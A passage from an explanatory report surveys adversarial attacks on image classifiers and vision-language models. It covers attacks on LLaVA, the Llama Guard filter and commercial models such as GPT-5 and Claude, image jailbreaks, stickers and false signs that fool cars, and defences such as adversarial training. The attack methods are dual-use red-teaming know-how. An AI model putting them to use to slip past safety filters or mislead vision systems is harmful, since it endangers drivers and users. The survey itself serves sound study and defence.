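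The versions still represented the same text in nearly the same way, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. For independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05 and the attacks mostly failed to transfer. The fine-tuning was light and used text, so the result is only indirect evidence about image classifiers. But it suggests that a private model can keep the weaknesses of the public model it was built from, even after all its weights have changed a little.

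### Direct attacks on models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and some text and replies in words. Most open ones have three parts: a vision encoder, a language model, and a small connecting network, often called a projector, that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. With the weights, an attacker can calculate a gradient through all three. The loss is

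$$L(x,p,y)=-\sum_{k}\log P(y_k\mid y_{<k},x,p),$$

where $p$ is the question, $y_k$ is the $k$-th word (or part of a word) of the answer, and $y_{<k}$ is everything before it. An untargeted attack raises this loss for the correct answer, and a targeted one lowers it for a sentence of the attacker's choice.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports surprisingly mild damage from PGD on 500 questions about photographs. At a budget of 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0%, and that of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision from 42.8% to 33.0%. Llama therefore lost 23% of its correct answers and LLaVA 10%, although the paper describes Llama as the model that lost less, particularly at large budgets. Meta reports 75.2% for the unattacked Llama model, so something in the test, perhaps the prompt format, probably lowered its accuracy even without the attack.

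The damage was probably mild because the attack was weak. Llama scored higher at a budget of 128/255 (37.4%) than at 4/255 (32.4%), even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. At 255/255 an attacker can replace the whole picture, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. The scoring was also generous, since it accepted any reply that contained one of the human answers or was contained in one.

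A stronger search was far more effective against a smaller version of LLaVA. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran 100 steps per attempt, used several correct answers in turn, and attacked again wherever the model still answered correctly. At 8/255, average accuracy on four sets of questions dropped from 54.6% to zero. They also made the model reply with a fixed sentence, such as "Please Reset Your Password", nearly every time they tried, whatever the photograph showed. However, they tested only 25 photographs with three sentences each and allowed 10,000 steps.

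Published safety filters have the same problem. Meta released a version of its Llama Guard filter that checks conversations containing pictures. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* cites tests in which PGD at 8/255 raised the filter's misclassification rate for harmful content from 21% to 70%. If a product runs this filter unchanged, an attacker can prepare pictures against the same weights the product uses.

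### Attacks that cross from one encoder to another

Malik and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between systems that share only some of their parts. They built four versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different vision encoders, attacked each one, and tested the altered images on the others. One version used the standard CLIP encoder. Another used FARE, which is CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples with a penalty for outputs that differ from the original's. The last two used AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, large encoders trained on adversarial examples throughout.

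The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Higher scores are better. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

| Perturbation computed on | Shown to CLIP | Shown to FARE | Shown to AdvXL-H | Shown to AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
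| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

The images that ruined the CLIP version's scores lowered those of the other three versions by less than four points each, although all four used the same language model and the attacker had calculated gradients through it. Sharing a language model therefore helped the attacker very little. Malik and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on the vision encoder, and is strong within a family of encoders but limited between families.

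The table supports only part of that. Perturbations computed on AdvXL-H lowered the score of its close relative AdvXL-G by about 15 points, but they lowered CLIP's by about as much and FARE's by 21. The comparison is also biased, because every encoder except CLIP had trained on adversarial examples and would resist small perturbations from any source. Two encoders from different families without adversarial training might share far more weaknesses than these did.

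The comparison between CLIP and FARE is the most useful one for a company that builds on a public encoder. FARE is CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples. It still gives outputs similar to CLIP's for ordinary pictures, but perturbations computed on CLIP barely affected it. The fine-tuning seems to have removed most of the advantage an attacker could get from the public original, at least for this attack. It also lowered accuracy on one set of questions about unaltered pictures from 75.7% to 66.7%.

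Perturbations computed on FARE, a hardened version of CLIP, were highly effective against CLIP itself. One possible reason is that fooling a hardened encoder requires exploiting a fairly general weakness, which the unhardened encoder shares. Publishing a hardened encoder may therefore give attackers a better surrogate for attacking related, unprotected models.

Adding a second encoder is a poor substitute for replacing a weak one. When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both AdvXL-G and CLIP, an attack at 8/255 cut the caption score to 10.9. With AdvXL-G alone it stayed at 75.6, and with CLIP alone it fell to 8.4. Their attacker had the weights of both encoders. The experiment doesn't cover a company that pairs a public encoder with a private one, where the attacker would have only the public encoder's weights.

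### Commercial models

GPT-5, Gemini and Claude are harder to attack because outsiders don't have their weights. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) made targeted attacks on all three with a method called VISTA. They tried to make each model describe a second picture of their choosing, so that it would describe a photograph of a panda, for example, as a dog.

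VISTA computes its perturbations on eight published vision encoders, most of them versions of CLIP. It also uses a vision-language model's replies to estimate which parts of the photograph matter most, and concentrates the changes there. In one version, the replies come from Qwen3-VL, an open model running on the attacker's own computer, and the commercial model receives nothing until the final test. In the other, they come from the commercial model itself, which takes 121 queries and costs 15 to 21 cents per picture.

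The study's summary gives success rates of "up to 93%" without queries and "up to 97%" with them. Both figures are for GPT-5, the easiest of the three models to attack. The averages are 79% and 84%. The table shows how much the rates depend on the model, the budget and the definition of success. M-Attack and FOA-Attack, two earlier methods, also send no queries.

| Attack and test conditions | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
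|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA, no queries, 16/255 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, 121 queries, 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| The same, similarity of at least 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| The same, similarity of at least 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| VISTA, 121 queries, 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| VISTA, 121 queries, 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| M-Attack, no queries, 16/255 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack, no queries, 16/255 | 92% | 84% | 20% |

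Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy judged each attack by having the commercial model describe both the altered picture and the picture it was supposed to resemble. An automatic judge rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.3 or more counted as a success. This threshold agrees fairly well with human opinion. Three people who hadn't seen the ratings judged the 300 results from the version without queries, and their majority votes gave success rates of 92%, 79% and 62%.

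The attack often misses details. The researchers gave each target picture three keywords, and without queries the model's description matched all three in only 19% of cases for GPT-5, 16% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. This matters much more to someone who wants a precise false description than to someone who only wants to keep a forbidden object out of the description.

A more serious qualification is that the main results use a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual limit. At 8/255 the attack still worked on GPT-5 most of the time, but almost never on Claude.

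Each rate comes from 100 pairs of pictures, so the 95% confidence intervals are fairly wide. For the version without queries, they run from 86% to 97% for GPT-5, from 72% to 88% for Gemini and from 54% to 73% for Claude. The attacker in that version sends no queries while preparing a picture, but the researchers used earlier results on these same three models to choose at least one of VISTA's settings.

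VISTA did no better than the earlier methods on GPT-5 and Gemini, within the margin of error. On Claude, however, it more than tripled the best earlier transfer rate of 20%, with no extra access to the model. Low transfer rates against a private model can therefore be a poor guide to its safety. They may reflect a weak attack method rather than an encoder too unlike the published ones for transfer to work.

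The models' usual handling of pictures did not seem to prevent the attack either. In a test on 50 images, saving the altered pictures as JPEG files left success on GPT-5 between 90% and 96%, although blurring them by averaging neighbouring pixels reduced it to 56%. The researchers also uploaded 100 of their pictures through the three services' ordinary web pages and report 92% success, compared with an average of 79% in the main experiment. They don't explain how they chose those 100 pictures, so 79% is the safer estimate.

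Letting a model reason before it answers didn't stop the attack. The version without queries succeeded 60% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, close to the 64% on the ordinary setting, and 81% of the time on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. There is very little evidence about newer models. The study includes one reply from GPT-5.5, which described an altered photograph of a dog as a set of craft tools, but gives no success rate for that model.

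### Image attacks that stay with one model

Other attackers have had much less success. In two 2024 studies, researchers tried to transfer image jailbreaks, which are pictures optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The pictures worked on the models they were optimised for and almost never on others, even when a picture had been optimised against eight models at once. Gupta and colleagues investigated why.

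Their argument starts with two imaginary networks that give the same output for every input but store information differently inside. The first computes $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal list of $H$ numbers. The second uses the same list after an invertible transformation, and undoes the transformation at the end:

$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big)=f(x).$$

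Any change to the input $x$ has the same effect on both networks, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly. If the attacker instead adds numbers $\delta$ to the internal list, the first network's output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. When $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first averages zero and typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the length of the list. For a list of 4,096 numbers, the second change is typically about 1/64 the size of the first, and half the time it has the opposite sign.

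In an experiment with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, pixel changes designed to fool one classifier transferred well to the others, but changes to an inner layer mostly didn't. The pixel changes were allowed to be far larger than usual, between a quarter and the whole of the pixel range, so the experiment is better evidence of this difference than of how often realistic attacks would transfer.

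Gupta and colleagues suggest that text is the true input of a vision-language model, so an image jailbreak acts more like a disturbance inside the model than an attack on its input, even though it changes pixels. The encoder and projector translate the picture into numbers that only that particular language model was trained to use.

The researchers have some good evidence for this. No two of the models they compared had similar representations of the same pictures after the projector. When they bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised those representations directly, the jailbreaks did transfer, but an attacker who can only upload a picture can't do this. Text jailbreaks also transferred, with success rates of up to 100% on some of the 14 models they hadn't been made for, though they failed completely on others.

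This doesn't contradict the results on GPT-5, because VISTA involves a different task. Models trained on similar pictures all have to connect dog-like patterns with the word "dog", even if they differ internally, so a perturbation that adds such patterns may work on many of them. There is no comparable reason to expect that a faint pattern that makes one model obey a harmful request will work on another. The evidence so far is that publishing a model helps attackers make other models misdescribe a picture, but helps them much less in controlling what those models do.

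This limit on transfer may not last. Gupta and colleagues tested only models with a separate encoder and projector, and they acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. They also point to research suggesting that models come to represent the world in more similar ways as they grow. If so, image jailbreaks might begin to transfer too.

### What one more release adds

The encoders that VISTA uses are already public, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer needs to know how much another release would add to the risk, but the experiments don't measure this. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested VISTA with parts of the method switched off, but those tests don't show how well the attack works with one encoder fewer.

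The comparison with older attacks gives only a rough idea of how much of the improvement came from having more published models and how much from better methods. An early method that used a single CLIP encoder succeeded on at most 4% of pictures against any of the three commercial models. Two others used several encoders and succeeded on at most 7%. More published models were therefore not enough for a high success rate, and better methods accounted for most of the improvement.

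Publishing another encoder much like CLIP would probably add little to what attackers can already do. A release seems more dangerous when other people's products contain the same weights, or when the released model is closely related to a private one. For example, if a company sells access to a large model and publishes a smaller one with the same vision encoder, attackers would have a much better surrogate for the large one than they could have found by guessing.

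## Do the attacks work on physical objects and in products people use?

Most of the attacks so far assume that the attacker can give the classifier an image file and set every pixel value in it. This is realistic for an upload filter or a chatbot. Against a door camera or a car, the attacker can only change what is in front of the lens, and the camera then produces the pixel values.

### What a camera does to a perturbation

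A printer cannot reproduce every colour that an attack program generates, and sunlight or shadow changes the colours again. Distance can weaken the attack even more, because an object that is further away fills fewer pixels, so each pixel blends several points of the pattern. If an attack raises one point by 8/255 and lowers its neighbour by the same amount, the changes cancel when one camera pixel covers both points, and the classifier receives the original colour. Turning the object or moving it sideways shifts the pattern onto other pixels, where the gradient may have the opposite sign. A car also films a sign for several seconds, so the perturbation has to keep working through many such changes in a row.

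Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how much of an ordinary attack's effect remains after the altered image is printed and photographed. They used the weights of Inception v3 to alter photographs, printed them beside unaltered copies on an office printer, and photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the page. A program then cropped the pictures from each photo and ran the network on them.

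The table gives the network's accuracy at a perturbation budget of 16/255, measured on 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack. The last column gives the share of successful adversarial examples that no longer fooled the network after being printed and photographed.

| Attack | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print | Stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
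| Iterative gradient sign | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The iterative attack that worked best on image files worked worst once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. Smaller perturbations also failed more often. When each pixel value could change by at most 2/255, 61.1% of the fast gradient sign examples stopped working. In separate tests on image files, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on most perturbations, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

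An attacker can choose which pictures to print. When the researchers kept only pictures that the network had confidently mislabelled in digital form, the network correctly classified only 5.1% of the photographed fast gradient sign examples. The same selection made the iterative attacks less successful, perhaps because the network's high confidence depended on fine details that the camera lost.

In these tests the camera always faced a flat sheet of paper. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO, a detector (a program that both locates and names objects in a scene), on the photographs. At 0.5 metres, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered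 with an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the perturbation had almost no effect. They concluded that a car would read an altered sign correctly in most frames.

Their evidence was weaker than their title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left little room for an attack to lower detection further. Distance didn't always help the detector either. With fast gradient sign perturbations computed on a separate sign classifier, YOLO's detection rate fell from 47% at 0.5 metres to 7% at 1.5 metres, a much steeper drop than for unaltered signs. The researchers had computed each perturbation for a single view. They asked whether anyone could make one that worked from most views, and another group published an answer the same month.

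### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, include the camera's likely effects in the calculation. At each step, their program makes many versions of the altered picture, for example turned, moved further away, darkened or with added noise. It then follows the average gradient over all of them. For a chosen label $t$, it looks for the picture $x'$ that maximises

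$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log P(t\mid r(x'))-\lambda\,d\big(r(x'),r(x)\big)\big],$$

where $r$ is a random change of view, $d$ measures the difference between the altered and original pictures in that view, and $\lambda$ sets how much this difference counts. If part of the pattern helps in one view and hurts in another, its effects tend to average out. The search keeps the parts that help in most views.

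For a solid object, each version is a computer rendering of the object in a different pose. For a given pose and lighting, every pixel is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, plus a constant. The program can therefore calculate the gradient with respect to those surface colours. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of their 3D printer.

They printed a turtle that Inception v3 was supposed to label "rifle" and a baseball that it was supposed to label "espresso". The network had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. They took 100 photos of each altered object from a variety of viewpoints:

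| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The researchers tested only two physical objects, but they also tested 200 simulated ones, for which the network returned the chosen label in 83.4% of views on average. The perturbation has to be larger to work across a wider range of views, so making the attack more reliable also makes it more visible.

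Small perturbations sometimes survive printing and photographing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the printed-photo experiment at budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary perturbations stopped working after printing, but a modified attack, which computes the loss on the picture as it looks after printing and photographing, often reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Those perturbations worked poorly when the network received the files directly, so they may depend heavily on the particular printer and camera, and an attacker rarely has that much control over someone else's camera.

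### Patches and stickers

Most physical attacks now use patterns that people can see but are unlikely to worry about. The attacker limits the area of the change or makes it look like something ordinary, instead of tightly limiting how much each pixel changes.

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues designed a sticker that makes a classifier ignore everything else in the picture. They computed it on five ImageNet networks at once, averaging over many photographs and over the sticker's position, size and rotation. When they photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, VGG-16 classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it classified the photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective. Brown and colleagues think the attack works because these networks must give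 each picture one label, so they learn to pick the most striking object, and the sticker is more striking to them than any real object.

The attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, and anyone can print the sticker from a shared file. The sticker sometimes fooled a phone app that the researchers had not used to compute it, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers could also disguise the sticker as a tie-dyed peace sign and keep much of its effect.

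In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They computed the pattern from photographs taken at different distances and angles, with simulated changes of brightness and position. A mask restricted the changes to a few patches that looked like graffiti, and an extra term in the loss discouraged colours that a printer could not reproduce. They chose where to put the patches by first running an attack on the whole sign that favoured few changes and noting where those changes fell.

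The researchers tested the stickers on two sign classifiers they had built, so they had the weights of both. The first, which could recognise 17 kinds of American sign, classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed-limit sign from all 15 fixed camera positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away. When they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while filming with a phone, it made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, misclassified the sign as intended in 80% of the fixed positions and 87.5% of the frames. A different set of stickers, arranged to spell "LOVE" and "HATE", had a success rate of only 66.67% against the first classifier.

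The researchers cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, so these rates don't cover the step in which a car has to find the sign. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of pictures for one classifier and 60% for the other, although at least 90% of the answers were still wrong.

Stickers and posters can mislead detectors too. In December 2017, three of the four researchers who had earlier said there was no need to worry made physical stop signs that fooled YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN, although they needed large perturbations (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

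### Tests on cars that people can buy

A research classifier returns an answer for every frame, but a car's software controls which results appear on the dashboard. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently misled a car's commercial sign reader in real driving conditions. Tests of this kind usually covered a single car model, so it was unclear how general the weakness was.

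Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already worked on detectors other than the ones they were made for. RP2 is by the group that made the stop-sign stickers, and SIB and FTE date from 2019 and 2022. They had no access to the weights of the cars' detectors, so they computed the patterns on two public ones, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They attached the patterns to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park and drove past each three times.

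Not every car could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model. In 28 of them, the car displayed the right sign on every run. In the other two, it never displayed the sign. The two successful attacks were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, both using the stop sign and against the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to research models in the original papers. The rates in those papers also poorly predicted which attacks would work on a car. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed every time, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and succeeded once.

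#### Why the cars were harder to fool

Part of the explanation seems to be that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment of the approach, whereas creating a false sign takes only one success.

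Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at chance $i$ with probability $f_i$. The chance of success over the whole approach is then

$$\text{hiding: } f_1f_2\cdots f_m, \qquad \text{false sign: } 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_m).$$

If an attacker has five attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, they hide a real sign 3% of the time and create a false one 97% of the time. The formula treats the attempts as independent. Stickers that work at 20 metres will often work at 18 metres too, so hiding a sign is probably somewhat easier than the formula implies.

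The researchers printed the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors on research detectors, and used the formula to estimate their success over a whole approach. The table gives the average success at different distances, followed by the estimate. For the columns with weights, they computed and tested each attack on the same detector. For transfer, they averaged the results over six other detectors.

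| Attack | With weights, average | With weights, whole approach | Transfer, average | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Having the weights raised the average success of all three attacks, but it gave only SIB a good chance of hiding a sign for the whole approach. RP2 and FTE were slightly less likely to do so with the weights than in transfer, but the target detectors were different, so this doesn't mean that weights make an attack worse. RP2 worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10.0% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and one gap like this is enough for the car to detect the sign. An attacker with the weights could look for these gaps and try to close them, which these older attacks were not designed to do.

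Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the attacks. The one car without memory withstood all six attacks against it, and the car that failed twice had memory. The researchers could not identify the other causes because the manufacturers keep their systems closed. They could rule out stored maps, because they had put up the signs only for the test.

Other features of the test probably favoured the cars. The car park's speed limit was 5 mph, at which a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 25 mph it would take less than five seconds and have fewer chances to detect the sign. The researchers also had to rebuild the attacks from published descriptions, and they tested only on sunny afternoons. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023, assuming that each brand uses much the same system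 in all its models.

#### False signs and other tricks

If the formula is roughly right, false signs should be the greater danger, and a later test on real cars supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes using an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a car's sign reader takes for a traffic sign. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The pictures misled the sign readers of two leading car brands in 97% of tests, across two types of sign and several positions. In a driving simulation, they always caused an unnecessary emergency stop.

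These are new pictures rather than small changes to existing ones, so they are adversarial examples only in a broad sense. They also must not look like traffic signs to people. When Ma and colleagues showed people the pictures from an earlier method, 68% recognised them as ordinary signs. Their own method uses the public model CLIP to guide the generator, and it worked on the two brands without access to either brand's weights.

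Some attacks target distance estimation rather than object recognition. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, a September 2026 news release from the University of Florida, describes one such attack on paired cameras. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made an autonomous vehicle's vision system underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that a striped fence can cause the same mistake without an attacker.

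*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision and concludes that sensor inputs are the most exposed part of the system. An attacker can use a printed sign or a light source and needs no access to the model or its training data. Examples include sunlight reflected from a mirror, which made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80, and patches that work only in a car's headlights at night.

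This ranking reflects how little an attacker needs, not how often the attacks succeed against cars on sale, and the 28 failed combinations on commercial cars show that the two can differ widely. Gupta and Passerone also complain that studies are hard to compare because they use different data, models and measures. A successful attack on one car model is also weak evidence that another is vulnerable, because cars use different sensors and combine their data differently. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo's latest robotaxi system combines 13 cameras with four laser scanners and six radar units. A car that interprets each sensor's data separately can check the results against each other, but if it merges the data earlier, a false signal from one sensor can affect the combined result.

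### Do criminals use these methods?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that few real attackers have any reason to keep their changes tiny. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A spammer or fraudster can usually use any picture that works, without having to stay close to a particular original.

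*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence for this from industry. In one case, fake login pages had got past a commercial detector that compares a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping logos, which cost almost nothing and require no knowledge of machine learning.

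Criminals do alter images to evade classifiers. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues found thousands of pornographic advertisements on Chinese social media that advertisers had altered to get past content filters, for example by adding noise, blurring the image or covering parts of it. Anyone can make such changes with ordinary editing software, so the images are not evidence that the advertisers computed gradients.

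The advertisements also show that attackers don't always need to hide what they are doing. An advertiser needs customers to recognise the picture, but doesn't mind if they can see that someone has edited it. Brown and colleagues made the point in 2017 that their sticker didn't need to be hidden either. Many systems process images without a person checking each one, and people who notice a strange pattern may take it for art.

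The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mainly demonstrations by researchers. Gupta and Passerone describe dozens of attacks on vehicle vision but no crime in which someone used one. They mention two well-known crashes, a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla and a collision in Arizona between a self-driving Uber and a pedestrian, as examples of unreliable vision systems, not of attacks. The Florida stripes and the false signs that misled two car brands came from university labs.

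The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses computed perturbations. A platform mostly learns about the pictures its filter catches, and a picture that gets through because of a perturbation looks much like one the filter missed by accident. Investigators would need the original picture, or a series of near-identical uploads, to tell the difference. A sticker on a road sign is easier to find afterwards, but it may still be mistaken for vandalism.

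Criminals seem more likely to target upload filters than cars. An attacker can control the uploaded file exactly, try again after a failure, and make money from each picture that gets through. Simple edits such as blurring and cropping may be enough for now. If platforms train their filters to handle these edits, computed perturbations will become more attractive, especially against filters built on published weights.

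## Can a classifier be made robust enough to publish safely?

A developer could publish a classifier's weights without this risk if an attacker could do nothing useful with them. Researchers have been trying to build such classifiers since 2014. They mostly measure progress by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Images that the model misclassifies without an attack also count as failures.

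Robust accuracy has to be very high to stop someone who has the weights, because they can test pictures in private and use only those that work. Suppose an advertiser has ten banned pictures, any of which would do, and a filter withstands the attack on 75% of pictures. If each picture succeeds or fails independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gets through.

### Adversarial training

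The most dependable defence so far is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014, and Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form in 2017:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

The maximum is the attacker's task, which is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The minimum is the developer's task, which is to find weights that keep the loss low even then, on average over the training pictures. Every change to the weights also changes the worst perturbation, so the computer alternates between the two:

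1. It takes a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and runs PGD to find a damaging perturbation for each picture.
3. It adds the perturbations to the pictures, keeps the correct labels, and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss, then starts again with a new batch.

The linear classifier that told pandas from gibbons shows how adversarial training changes the weights. Its worst-case loss can be calculated exactly, because the worst perturbation always lowers the correct class's score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the two classes are equally common, a weight adds more to that score on average than the perturbation removes only if the colour value it multiplies differs by more than $2\epsilon$ between the average panda photograph and the average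 gibbon photograph. When $\epsilon$ is 4/255, that is eight steps of brightness. Training pushes the network to ignore smaller differences, including some that would have helped it classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues described these useful but fragile patterns, and losing them is one reason robust networks tend to be less accurate.

Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, trains the network on ordinary pictures and adds a penalty when its answer changes under attack. Giving the penalty more weight makes the network more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary pictures.

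The repeated attacks also make training require much more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step takes nine times the usual computation when the attack takes ten steps. Free adversarial training needs less because it calculates the gradients for both the pixels and the weights in a single backward pass. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbations can build up.

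Projected gradient descent (PGD) only approximates the maximum loss, so it can miss a damaging perturbation during training, and the network may never learn to resist it. If the same search misses that perturbation again during testing, the weakness will go undetected.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and either try to clean the picture first or add a second model that rejects suspicious pictures. Many seemed to work very well until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

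If a program rounds every colour value to one of eight levels before the classifier receives the picture, most tiny changes disappear in the rounding. The gradient with respect to the original pixels is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to find adversarial examples. These examples still exist, because a value close to a threshold jumps to the next level after a very small change. Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, had the same flaw.

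An attacker who knows about the rounding can include it when calculating the classifier's answer and leave it out when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate but often points in a useful direction. If the defence adds random noise instead, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws of the noise, much as Athalye and colleagues averaged over camera angles. An attack designed around a particular defence is called adaptive.

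*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measures how much attackers gain from knowing the defense, using AI agents that process web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression as the defense, an agent's accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about it and 8.3% when the attacker did. For random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages and visible perturbations, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but both drops are well outside the margin of error. More elaborate purifiers add noise and then use an image generator to remove it along with the perturbation. Adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defense, have lowered the robustness reported for those as well.

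Detectors have a similar weakness. An attacker who has the weights of both the classifier and the detector can treat them as one model with an extra label, "rejected", and search for a picture that gets a wrong label without being rejected. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. By their count, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight defences in a 2018 paper, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in a 2020 paper. Breaking a single defence is now so routine that researchers rarely consider it worth publishing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that progress has been slow even on small perturbations, and partly blame careless testing.

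### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2020 Croce and Hein tried to make the testing of defences more reliable with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so that a defence's inventors can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones. The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the second uses the same version to target particular wrong labels. The second attack's loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so it stays the same if a defence multiplies all the logits by a hundred. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, the Square Attack, needs no gradient, so it can succeed where the gradient is hidden. A classifier counts as robust on a picture only if all four attacks fail.

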